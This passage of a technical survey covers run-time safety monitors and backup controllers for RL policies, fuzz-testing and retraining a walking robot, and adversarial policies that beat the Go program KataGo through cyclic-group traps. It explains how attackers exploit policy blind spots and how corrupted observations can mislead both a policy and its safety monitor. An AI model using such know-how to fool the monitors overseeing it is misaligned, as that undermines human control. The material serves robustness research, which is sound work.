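They then train the backup controller by reinforcement learning. It receives one reward for reaching states that the detector marks as safe and another for a larger safety margin. When the system is running, the detector checks every state. The backup controller acts in any state marked unsafe, and the original policy acts in the rest.

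The arrangement is older than deep reinforcement learning. Engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the same combination of a capable but untrusted controller, a simple safe one and a monitor that switches between them.

Xiong and colleagues tested their version in two ways. They first replayed attacks found on the original policy, then ran a new search against the protected system. These are some of the results:

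| Task and policy | Unsafe starts, random | Unsafe starts, search | Old attacks stopped | Reduction in a new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 0.41% | 5.27% | 97.8% | 28.0% |
| HalfCheetah, DDPG | 1.63% | 11.84% | 88.2% | 67.3% |
| Ant, A2C | 0.17% | 1.26% | 82.6% | 66.2% |
| Ant, SAC | 2.82% | 14.83% | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| Humanoid, PPO | 0.38% | 2.00% | 91.9% | 22.9% |
| F-16, PPO | 0.01% | 2.60% | 96.4% | 96.7% |

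On Hopper, the protection stopped nearly all the old attacks, but a new search still found 72% as many unsafe states as before. The humanoid shows a similar gap. The backup controller leads the robot through states that the original policy never visited, and the detector hasn't learned which of those are dangerous. The F-16 protection worked almost equally well against the old attacks and a new search. Xiong and colleagues ran only one round of search and training, and a second would be an obvious next step for Hopper.

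Sometimes no backup can prevent a failure, for example when a robot's momentum will make it fall whatever it does. A learned backup may also fail where a better one would succeed. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports that a recovery policy completed its task 97% to 100% of the time on HalfCheetah and the four-legged robot Go1, but only 70% to 91% on Ant.

### The cost of false alarms

When the detector marks a safe state as unsafe, the backup takes over unnecessarily. Xiong and colleagues don't report how often this happens, but the protection changed the average return by only 5.78%, which suggests that unnecessary interventions were either rare or mostly harmless.

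They also varied the detector's threshold. On Ant, a more sensitive detector stopped more attacks but sharply reduced the return. On Hopper and the humanoid, too many interventions made the robot less safe, because the backup had learned to rescue the robot and hand control back, not to run it for long periods. More interventions made the simulated F-16 safer without reducing its performance, perhaps because flying level is both the task and the safest thing to do.

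Later studies measure false alarms directly. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector that warns when a walking humanoid is about to fall, so that a second policy can protect its head and hands. The detector misclassified 0.06% of stable states and gave an average warning of 0.41 seconds. Labelling a longer stretch before each impact as "falling" extended the warning to 0.70 seconds but raised the false-alarm rate to 0.16%.

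Even a false-alarm rate of 0.06% can be high, because the detector runs 50 times a second. If errors were independent, it would raise a false alarm about every 33 seconds. Real errors probably come in clusters, and the detector made none when Meng and colleagues gently pushed the physical robot. Still, we can't tell much from a rate per state about how often the robot would drop to the floor unnecessarily.

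### Switching compared with a single retrained policy

Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, compared run-time protection with retraining on the same task, a front flip by a simulated humanoid under random disturbances. Their system, VAPS, has two backups. One abandons the flip and tries to land the humanoid on its feet, and the other makes it fall in a way that protects its head and hands.

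One network predicts the probability that the robot will get through the next second without falling if it continues the flip, and another predicts this for the feet-first landing. VAPS continues the flip while the first probability is above 0.2. Below that, it tries to land if the second probability is above 0.87, and otherwise starts the protective fall. It can switch from the landing to the protective fall, but never back to the flip.

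For comparison, Ju and colleagues retrained the flip policy with penalties for the same kinds of damage. They also trained single networks to imitate the switching system, and simulated all the options to choose the correct backup for each training example.

| System | Flip completed | Head hit the ground | Any fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip policy alone | 62.1% | 27.7% | 37.9% |
| Landing as the only backup | 59.6% | 5.0% | 7.4% |
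| Protective fall as the only backup | 59.6% | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| VAPS, both backups | 59.6% | 1.6% | 26.1% |
| Retrained with damage penalties | 61.9% | 24.0% | 37.9% |
| Imitation with the fewest head impacts | 56.3% | 10.1% | 42.3% |

VAPS lowered the success rate by 2.5 percentage points. It can only do this by interrupting flips that would have worked, so it seems to have interrupted about 4% of those, although Ju and colleagues had set the threshold to keep false alarms below 1% on separate test runs. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 restored the success rate to about 62%, with head impacts in 4.6% of flips, which is still far better than the result of retraining.

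This is strong evidence for switching in very fast movements, where completing the flip and falling safely require opposite actions. It is weaker evidence about BAT, because Ju and colleagues trained both backups from a collection of dangerous states but don't describe starting the retrained policy from those states. If it had been trained from them, it might have learned to protect its head more often.

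The protection also worked on a physical robot doing side flips. In 15 of 18 trials, the policy in control at the end succeeded at its own task.

A detector can still overestimate the safety of states unlike those in its training data. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) address this by training a policy to seek states where the monitor's predictions are uncertain, while avoiding states the monitor confidently classifies as unrecoverable. This resembles the second round of search that Hopper needed.

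### Protection on a real F-16

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested run-time protection on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Their system, Guardrails, doesn't use a learned detector. It simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's present state and finds the smallest safety margin *h* along the way. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

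$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{backup}},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,h)}$$

Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has control. When the backup has no margin left, λ is 1 and the pilot's command has no effect. The constant β sets how abruptly control shifts between the pilot and the backup.

The pilot tried to break through altitude limits and leave a permitted area. Guardrails completed all 14 tests. It exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g, and the aircraft bounced gently when the pilot kept pushing towards an altitude limit. Guardrails also began to intervene quite far above the altitude floor.

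This approach commonly intervenes too early. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that such systems judge the main policy by what would happen if the backup took over. They may therefore override a policy that would have stayed safe by itself. Xiong and colleagues' detector has the opposite weakness. It predicts whether the original policy will fail but not whether the backup can still help, while VAPS predicts both.

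A human flew the aircraft in all 14 tests, so the results don't show how well Guardrails would supervise a learned policy. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the same aircraft carried both an autonomous agent and new safety rules in April 2026, but gives no results.

### False readings, and which repair to choose

Xiong and colleagues changed the true state, and their detector received it correctly. An observation attack could mislead both the policy and the detector. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a safety filter can fail together with the system it protects if both use the same corrupted camera images. *GUARDIAN* (2026) describes a filter that finds every possible true state consistent with a false reading and chooses the safest action for the whole set. This requires knowing how strong the attack is, and a strong attack could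 leave so many possible states that no action is safe in all of them.

When the readings are reliable, the choice between retraining the policy and protecting it at run time depends largely on how common the failures are and what a backup would have to do. The Overcooked agents failed in most altered kitchens. A detector would hand almost every game to the backup, which would have to be able to cook, so a developer might as well retrain the policy. The F-16 policy seldom failed, and its backup only has to keep the aircraft flying safely, so run-time protection suits it. Run-time protection also leaves the policy's behaviour unchanged wherever the detector does not trigger, whereas retraining can introduce regression faults anywhere.

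A developer can also use both, but changing the policy changes which states are dangerous. When Meng and colleagues switched walking policies, they had to retrain the detector. But the protective policy worked without further training and halved the peak impact force compared with letting the joints go limp.

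## BipedalWalker: repairing a walking robot from crashes found by fuzzing

A policy that seldom fails is hard to retrain because a developer must first find enough failures for it to learn from. BipedalWalker is a simulated two-legged robot that must cross ground with steps, pits and stumps, and a publicly available policy for it falls on about 1.6% of random terrains. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used six methods to search for terrains that make the robot fall. They retrained the policy separately on the falls each method found, then tested each retrained policy against all six methods.

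Most of these methods are forms of fuzzing, a common type of software testing. A fuzzer generates many variations of a program's input, runs the program on each, and records the ones that make it crash. When the program is a policy, the input is the starting condition, such as the terrain or the positions of other cars, and a crash can be a fall or a collision. The fuzzer doesn't change the policy, and it doesn't interfere after the episode starts.

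### How fuzzers choose what to vary

Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) decided to vary starting conditions in *MDPFuzz* after an experiment with a driving policy. Forcing the steering hard left or right in one random frame out of 100 never caused a crash in 1,000 runs. Even forcing it in half the frames caused crashes in only 11.5% of runs. In TORCS, one well-timed command was enough to cause a crash, so the low crash rates here are probably due more to the random timing than to steering errors being harmless in general.

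MDPFuzz begins with a pool of random starting conditions, called seeds. It runs the policy from each seed *s* and from a slightly altered copy, and compares the returns *R*:

$$\text{sensitivity}(s)=\frac{|R(s)-R(s+\Delta)|}{\|\Delta\|}$$

MDPFuzz picks sensitive seeds more often, alters them at random and runs the policy again. On BipedalWalker, it changes the types of ground but keeps flat stretches between obstacles, so that a good walker can always get through. If the robot falls, MDPFuzz records a crash. Otherwise, it adds the new terrain to the pool if the return was lower than the old seed's or if a statistical model rates the sequence of states as unfamiliar.

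The check for unfamiliar sequences was a poor use of time. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious bugs in the original MDPFuzz code and wrote their own version. Without the check, their version found at least as many failures as with it in all seven tasks, and 175% more in an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Kang and colleagues cite these results as their reason for using an updated MDPFuzz.

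CureFuzz, which He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, introduced, gives novelty a larger role. It measures novelty in the same way as RICE's exploration bonus and picks seeds in proportion to

$$E(s)=e^{-\alpha R}+e^{\beta i}+\gamma\rho$$

Here *i* is the average novelty of the states in the episode, and ρ is how far apart the episode and a slightly altered copy end. The constants α, β and γ set the balance between low return, novelty and sensitivity.

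SeqDivFuzz saves time by stopping runs early. According to Kang and colleagues, it uses a network to compare the run in progress with earlier ones and ends the run if they are too similar.

QDFuzz comes from research on fault diversity. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) argue that a tester should look for varied and informative failures rather than as many as possible, since a long list of similar car crashes may reveal only one fault. Their method divides the policy's possible behaviours into a grid. It keeps the starting condition with the lowest return in each cell, then alters these to fill more cells or find lower returns. Two very different terrains fall in the same cell if the robot behaves the same way on both.

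Someone has to choose the behavioural features that define the grid. *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, by Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, describes a later version that can use general features computed from repeated runs with some randomness. The failures it found were more varied, and their number was not significantly lower.

The comparison also includes random testing and G-Model, a non-fuzzing method from *Generative Model-Based Testing on Decision-Making Policies* (2023). G-Model trains a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to produce starting conditions that lead to unfamiliar final states.

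### Twelve hours of crashes

Kang and colleagues ran each method five times, for 12 hours each time, in three environments. The policies failed from 1.1% of random starts in MountainCar (the valley task from the RICE experiments), 1.6% in BipedalWalker, and 7.2% in the driving simulator CARLA.

Some starting conditions might make any policy fail, so Kang and colleagues ran a second, independently trained policy on every failed case and counted the failure only if the second policy succeeded. This check can discard real weaknesses that both policies share. The second BipedalWalker policy never failed in their random tests, but the second CARLA policy failed in 2.5% of them, so the check is less reliable in CARLA.

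| Method | MountainCar crashes | BipedalWalker crashes | CARLA crashes | Share of BipedalWalker tests that count as crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 1.81% |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 3.32% |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 5.56% |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 1.04% |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 1.14% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 1.32% |

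On BipedalWalker, QDFuzz had the highest success rate per test, but MDPFuzz found more crashes because it ran nearly three times as many tests. G-Model, CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz had lower success rates than random testing. SeqDivFuzz completed only 7,413 tests, compared with 444,764 for random testing.

CureFuzz's developers had reported the opposite ranking, with 658 BipedalWalker crashes for CureFuzz and 126 for MDPFuzz. The updated MDPFuzz probably explains part of the reversal. CureFuzz's count also looks odd because it was exactly 1,000 in all five runs, the same as the number of seeds each run started with. Kang and colleagues note that CureFuzz discards seeds aggressively and ran out of them within eight hours. If it drops a seed after one crash, its count can't exceed 1,000, however fragile the robot is.

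The methods had almost no crash-producing seeds in common, which Kang and colleagues take as evidence that the methods explore different regions. At least for BipedalWalker, this evidence is weaker than it seems. Fifteen numbers describe each terrain, and even with only four possible values per number, there would be about a billion terrains. If random testing and MDPFuzz both drew their crashes at random from the 1.6% of terrains that make the robot fall, they would have only about six exact terrains in common.

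Kang and colleagues also grouped the crashes, once by terrain and once by the robot's movements. Two groups seems to be the minimum. By movement, QDFuzz's crashes formed 16.4 groups on average, random testing's 15.8 and MDPFuzz's 13.0, while the other methods' crashes formed only two. By terrain, SeqDivFuzz's crashes formed eight groups and every other method's formed two. Crashes can therefore vary in terrain while the falls are similar, or the reverse.

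### The repair recipe

Kang and colleagues repaired the robot separately with the crashes each method found. They split the recorded episodes into transitions, each with a state, the action taken, the reward, the next state and whether the episode ended. Every repair used 10,000 transitions from crashes and 90,000 from the robot's original training.

They gave each crash transition a sampling weight of 10 and each normal one a weight of 1, so crash transitions made up about 53% of the samples drawn for training, though they were 10% of the data. Training ran for 50,000 updates at a very low learning rate of 10⁻⁷.

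During these updates, the robot learned only from recordings, without practising on any terrain. The crash recordings contain falls but no examples of how to avoid them. Training can lower the estimated value of the actions that led to a fall, but it can't test whether another action would have worked. Wang and Liu's Overcooked agents, by contrast, could try alternatives in the altered kitchens.

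Earlier repairs used correct actions as training labels. Pang and colleagues labelled each crash frame by hand with the best action, then retrained the aircraft collision-avoidance system. MDPFuzz found 139 crashes before the repair and 29 afterwards, and the average reward in ordinary cases hardly changed. Using CureFuzz's crashes, He and colleagues followed the same procedure and reported a 73% reduction. Both studies retested the repaired system only with the fuzzer that had supplied the training data.

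Kang and colleagues got these results by retesting each repaired robot with the method that had found the crashes used to repair it. They also ran every repaired robot on the same 1,000 random terrains, where the original robot failed on 1.6%. Regression faults are falls on terrains that the original robot could cross.

| Source of crashes | Crashes before | Crashes after | Change | Failure rate after | Regression faults |
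|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 4,399 | 4,044 | −8.1% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| MDPFuzz | 8,952 | 7,203 | −19.5% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| QDFuzz | 2,418 | 1,414 | −41.5% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| G-Model | 773 | 664 | −14.1% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 85 | 75 | −11.8% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| CureFuzz | 804 | 804 | 0.0% | 1.7% | 1.3% |

The counts before repair are lower than in the first comparison, and Kang and colleagues don't explain why.

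### Old falls exchanged for new ones

The failure rates changed little, but the repairs greatly changed which terrains the robot fell on. If the regression figures are shares of all 1,000 terrains, the MDPFuzz repair fixed 12 of the original 16 falls and introduced nine, leaving 13. The random-testing repair fixed 10 and introduced 20. Across the six repairs, the robot stopped falling on between 10 and 14 of the original 16 terrains and began falling on between nine and 20 others.

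Even the largest change in the failure rate, from 1.6% to 2.6%, could be partly chance. If a repair were as likely to break a terrain as to fix one, a split as uneven as 20 to 10 would occur about one time in ten. The 12-hour random retest also found 8.1% *fewer* crashes in the same robot. It covers far more terrains, but it counts only falls that the second policy avoids, and the number of tests run in 12 hours can vary.

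Kang and colleagues don't report results for a robot that received the same number of updates on normal transitions alone. This control would show how many of the new falls come from the crash data and how many would occur after any small change to the policy.

### Testing each repair with every method

The cross-tests show how well each repair worked against searches that hadn't supplied its training data. The top row gives the number of crashes each method found in the original robot. The other rows give the change after repair, so a minus sign means fewer crashes.

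| Source of crashes | Random test | MDPFuzz test | CureFuzz test | G-Model test | SeqDivFuzz test | QDFuzz test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 4,399 | 8,952 | 804 | 773 | 85 | 2,418 |
| Random testing | −8.1% | −24.5% | −0.2% | −7.9% | +15.3% | −51.2% |
| MDPFuzz | −10.7% | −19.5% | −0.7% | −9.1% | +23.5% | −59.3% |
| CureFuzz | +47.8% | +26.1% | 0.0% | −13.1% | +17.6% | −57.7% |
| G-Model | +27.6% | +15.3% | −2.4% | −14.1% | +17.6% | +2.9% |
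| SeqDivFuzz | −17.5% | −6.7% | −2.0% | −11.9% | −11.8% | −79.5% |
| QDFuzz | +15.1% | +30.7% | −1.5% | −19.5% | +22.4% | −41.5% |

Repairing the robot with crashes found by CureFuzz, G-Model or QDFuzz made it fall more often in random testing, the closest of these tests to ordinary use. All three repairs also increased the number of crashes MDPFuzz found.

Kang and colleagues highlight QDFuzz's improvement of 41.5% as the largest, but that figure compares results from different tests. When QDFuzz tested all six robots, the one repaired with QDFuzz's crashes came second to last. Repairs with crashes from random testing, MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz reduced the number of crashes QDFuzz found by 51% to 80%. A developer who tested each repaired robot only with the method that found its repair crashes would choose a repair that made the robot worse on random terrains.

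They attribute the 47.8% increase after the CureFuzz repair to overfitting to that fuzzer. Overfitting should at least improve the robot's results against CureFuzz, but the count stayed at 804. However, CureFuzz's counts can't confirm or rule out overfitting, because they stayed between 785 and 804 whichever repair the robot had received. This fits the suspicion that the number of seeds limits the count. The QDFuzz repair more clearly helps against its own fuzzer and does harm elsewhere.

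Only the repair based on SeqDivFuzz's crashes reduced crashes in every test, by 2.0% to 79.5%. Kang and colleagues credit the fuzzer's preference for diverse runs. But the QDFuzz repair did harm, even though QDFuzz also searches for diversity and its crashes formed the most groups when sorted by movement. If diversity is the reason for SeqDivFuzz's success, varied terrain may matter more than varied ways of falling.

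Another possible explanation is the number of crashes each fuzzer found. SeqDivFuzz found only 85, so its data set of 10,000 transitions held an average of more than 100 per crash. MDPFuzz found 8,952, which would give about one transition per crash if the program drew evenly from them. The robot repaired with SeqDivFuzz's data may therefore have learned from long stretches before each fall, and the one repaired with MDPFuzz's data may have learned from scattered moments. Repeating both repairs with 85 crashes each would distinguish between the two explanations.

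Testing with SeqDivFuzz itself found too few crashes for the results to mean much. The counts ranged from 75 to 105, so an apparent 23.5% deterioration is only 20 extra crashes.

### Predicting a fall

Crashes can also be used to train a monitor that warns of a failure so that, for example, a backup controller can take over. Pang and colleagues built one from the activity inside the policy's network. Kang and colleagues instead trained a classifier on the robot's observations and actions, using the last 25 steps before each fall and random 25-step stretches of successful walks.

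The classifier was right 96.8% to 100% of the time when the training and test crashes came from the same search method, and 93.2% to 100% of the time when they came from different methods. Kang and colleagues conclude that crashes share warning signs regardless of which method finds them.

Only 30% of the samples were crashes, however, so a monitor that never gave a warning would be right 70% of the time. The lowest score came from a monitor trained on random-testing crashes and tested on CureFuzz's. It raised false alarms on only 0.24% of normal samples, so nearly all its errors must have been missed crashes, amounting to about 22% of the crashes it was tested on. Monitors trained on MDPFuzz's or QDFuzz's crashes missed about as many.

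CureFuzz's crashes were some of the worst data for repairing the robot but fairly good data for predicting its falls. A monitor trained on them had at least 95% accuracy against every method. Unusual crashes may be less of a problem for a monitor because it only has to recognise them and doesn't change how the robot walks on ordinary ground.

Low false-alarm rates also add up, as they did for SafeFall. If the monitor checks 12 separate stretches of a 300-step walk, with a 0.24% chance of a false alarm on each and independent errors, it would raise a false alarm in 2.8% of walks, whereas the robot falls in only 1.6%. The experiment also doesn't show how early the monitor can give a useful warning. All the crash samples end in a fall, and by then it may be too late for a backup to help.

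### Starting with the hardest cases

A successful repair makes the next search harder, because failures become rarer and the returns contain less information about where they are. In Cart Pole, where a cart balances a pole, every successful run earns exactly 500 points, so these runs provide no guidance for a fuzzer that looks for low returns.

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) uses knowledge of the task instead. Its method, Prior Random Testing (PRT), tries the hardest starting conditions first and then spreads its tests evenly. Suppose a starting speed can lie between 0 and 1, and PRT has already tested 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. It next tests a speed near 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest speed already tested, and then one near 0.5.

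This rule reaches the extremes early, which suits Cart Pole because a fast or tilted start is harder to balance. In MountainCar, the hardest start should be near the middle of the range, at the bottom of the valley with no speed, so PRT swaps the middle and the edges for that task.

Lin and colleagues, a different group from the one behind the strategically-timed attack, tested policies that failed in 0.06% to 0.23% of random cases. These are the average numbers of tests before the first failure:

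| Task | PRT | Random testing | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | Diversity search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 63 | 492 | 2,341 | 2,183 | 1,617 |
| Lunar Lander | 70 | 533 | 616 | 614 | 567 |
| MountainCar | 444 | 2,177 | 96 | 1,502 | 656 |
| Humanoid | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 | 1,117 | 1,789 |

The diversity search is the method behind QDFuzz. MDPFuzz needed the fewest tests in MountainCar, where returns fall gradually around the failures, which guides the search towards them. The failures there were also some distance from the middle, where PRT tested first. PRT still found its first failure sooner, in 2.2 seconds on average compared with 4.7 for MDPFuzz, because it spends less time choosing each test. On the humanoid robot, PRT's lead over CureFuzz and the diversity search wasn't statistically significant.

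The amount of testing needed to find the first failure is a different measure from the crash counts in Kang and colleagues' comparison. It is useful to a developer checking whether a repaired policy still has any weakness, whereas retraining requires many failures.

Lin and colleagues also mapped the failures of policies trained with different algorithms on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and MountainCar. Many failures formed solid blocks in the regions where the task is hardest, and these blocks appeared across training algorithms. Other failures were isolated points elsewhere.

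Blocks of failures should be easier to repair, because training on a few starts inside one may protect the rest. Training on an isolated failure doesn't protect other starts, and a small change to the policy may remove that failure while creating another. Repairing BipedalWalker exchanged old falls for new ones, which would fit this pattern, but Lin and colleagues didn't test the walker or retrain any policy. They do suggest that larger obstacles are its hardest cases. Mapping the walker's falls by obstacle size before and after a repair would show whether the new ones form blocks or are scattered.

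## KataGo: retraining a Go program on positions an attacker exploits

The fuzzers chose a terrain and then did not intervene as the robot moved through it. An opponent in a game can respond to every move, so it can steer its victim into situations that are hard to find by varying only the starting conditions. The fallen opponents in *Adversarial Policies* did this to simulated robots.

In one of the contests, a humanoid has to run past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of episodes, while an adversarial one won 86% without standing up. When the blocker's position was hidden from the runner, the runner won 99% of episodes against the adversary but lost to the normal blocker more often than when it could see the position.

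Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to deal with the normal blocker. Training against both opponents reduced this problem, though the normal blocker still won 57% of episodes, about ten points more than before retraining. New adversaries trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the first adversary had, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

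The runner was not an expert, so a much more capable victim might have been less vulnerable to attack. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human player.

### Training an opponent for KataGo

KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores how the game might continue. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

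Wang and colleagues' attacker has a network and search similar to KataGo's, but it trains against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. Its search also uses KataGo's network to choose KataGo's moves, whereas ordinary self-play assumes that the opponent plays as the searcher does. The attacker can query the network but can't read its weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions that used more search as the attacker's win rate rose.

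The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This attacker won 99.9% of games against a KataGo network from June 2022 that used no search. Wang and colleagues fixed this with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. They repeated the training against the patched program and found a weakness that has been much harder to fix.

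### A ring of stones

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

The second attacker starts by placing a few stones that look lost. KataGo surrounds them, and its own stones form a ring, which Wang and colleagues call a cyclic group. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the stones inside it or some of those outside. In one game, it had until move 189 to do this, and a person who had played for a few months might have found the move. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the attacker captures the ring.

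David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggests that the network works out a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information would come back to where it started, and the network would count the same liberties again. A ring with four liberties might then look as safe as a group with eight or twelve. Wang and colleagues found positions where changing one stone broke the ring and drastically changed KataGo's evaluation, although it hardly affected the state of the game.

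Against the June 2022 network, the attacker won all 1,000 games when KataGo used no search and 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, enough to play well above human level. The attacker won 82% at 1 million visits and 72% at 10 million, but each of these two figures comes from only 50 games. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

More search therefore helps, but the attacker partly compensates by setting traps that take more moves to close. In a sample of its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, the last chance to save the ring came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 for an earlier version of the attacker playing against KataGo at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues also took five positions that KataGo had misplayed at 1 million visits and had it search each again with 1 billion. It still chose a losing move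 in all five.

The attacker is a poor player that ranked at about novice level on a public Go server and lost to amateurs. KataGo's self-play never revealed the weakness because such rings are rare in normal games, so the program loses little by misjudging them. State C in the invented table poses the same problem, since the agent almost never enters it until an attacker steers it there.

### Other programs and human players

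Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. The attacker's search still modeled its opponent as KataGo, so these rates probably understate how vulnerable the two programs are.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, did much better after studying the attacker's games and using its method without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the server at the time, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other players have since beaten FineArt and Sai in the same way. The weakness is therefore a general misjudgement that people can learn to exploit, which is more serious than a single unlucky sequence of moves.

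### Starting games from the dangerous positions

In December 2022, David Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. Wu picked these by hand from the attacker's games and added contrasting versions, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players reported other kinds of ring. KataGo played both sides from these positions, so it could learn to save a ring as well as capture one.

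By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the retrained networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. The new version was also more specialised, winning 56% of games against the June 2022 network, compared with 97% for the original.

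In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks. The network from December 2023 never lost to the original attacker, but a newly trained attacker won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits. Another attacker exploited a different weakness by getting KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids it, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 visits but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

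Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the December attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which captures larger, elongated rings. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

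Hand-picked positions cover only the attacks that people have already seen. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated the process, starting from the June 2022 network and the original attacker. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim on 18% games against the latest attacker and 82% self-play, then trained the attacker against the improved victim.

At 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it was training with. The final victim, from January 2024, also beat all earlier attackers. But the ninth attacker, trained against this victim, won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

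The later of the nine rounds may have taught the victim less than full rounds would have. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues cut some attack rounds short. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did badly against victims that used as few as 16 visits, so the next victim in each case had only a weak opponent to learn from.

The repeated training still seems to have protected more broadly than the hand-picked positions. The ninth attacker won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never trained against. The attacker built for that network won only 5% against the final victim of the nine rounds.

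This protection made the program play worse. With both sides using 4,096 visits, the final victim lost 66% of games to the June 2022 network it started from, although it was still far stronger than any human. KataGo's official networks, which trained on far fewer adversarial games, kept improving.

### A different kind of network

All the programs that had lost to cyclic attacks probably used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. If this causes the miscounting, a transformer might avoid it because it can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch by self-play, without any cyclic positions. It reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals.

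The original attacker, which had never played against the transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. On an 11 × 11 board, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning a position that Black was winning. Swapping one stone to break the ring lowered the estimate to 1.7%, which was about right.

A deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues report that another team's mixture of the two designs was more robust but still vulnerable. They consider self-play a likely cause of the vulnerability, because a program that plays only against copies of itself has little incentive to explore strange positions. The transformer did become more vulnerable as self-play made it stronger. But they didn't train a program by a different method, so this explanation remains untested.

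### Repaired positions and remaining errors

This table compares an older attack on each victim with a newly trained one. Compute is in GPU-days (days of work on one V100 graphics processor), and the total includes training any earlier attacker that the new one started from.

| Victim | Older attack wins | New attack wins | Visits, new attack | Total cost of new attack | Share of victim's training | Cost of last stage |
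|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 (no defence) | – | 97% | 4,096 | 2,223 | 10% | 2,223 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% | 47% | 4,096 | 3,378 | 13% | 1,155 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 4,096 | 4,476 | 13% | 1,098 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% | 75% | 4,096 | 3,671 | 9% | 293 |
| Nine rounds, January 2024 | about 3% | 59% | 4,096 | 7,337 | 26% | 1,005 |
| Transformer, January 2024 | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 | 2,632 | 467% | 409 |

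The older attack is the original one in all but two cases. The May 2024 network faced the December attack, and the nine-round victim faced the eighth attacker at about 300 visits. The transformer's 467% is so high because the transformer had much less training than KataGo.

The gap between the two win-rate columns is the clearest evidence in any of these cases that replaying old attacks can't show whether a repair holds. Someone who tested only with those attacks would have declared the weakness fixed in May 2023, and again in December 2023. As with the repaired walking robot, success against the attacks that produced the training data poorly predicted success against other attacks.

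The rise from 47% to 75% doesn't mean that KataGo became easier to exploit. Each figure shows only how well one attacker did by the time its training stopped, and how well training goes depends heavily on luck and the starting point. The December 2023 attacker settled on a narrow type of ring that may have been hard to improve. The attacker built for the May 2024 network did better than the December attacker even against the December network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits compared with 27%.

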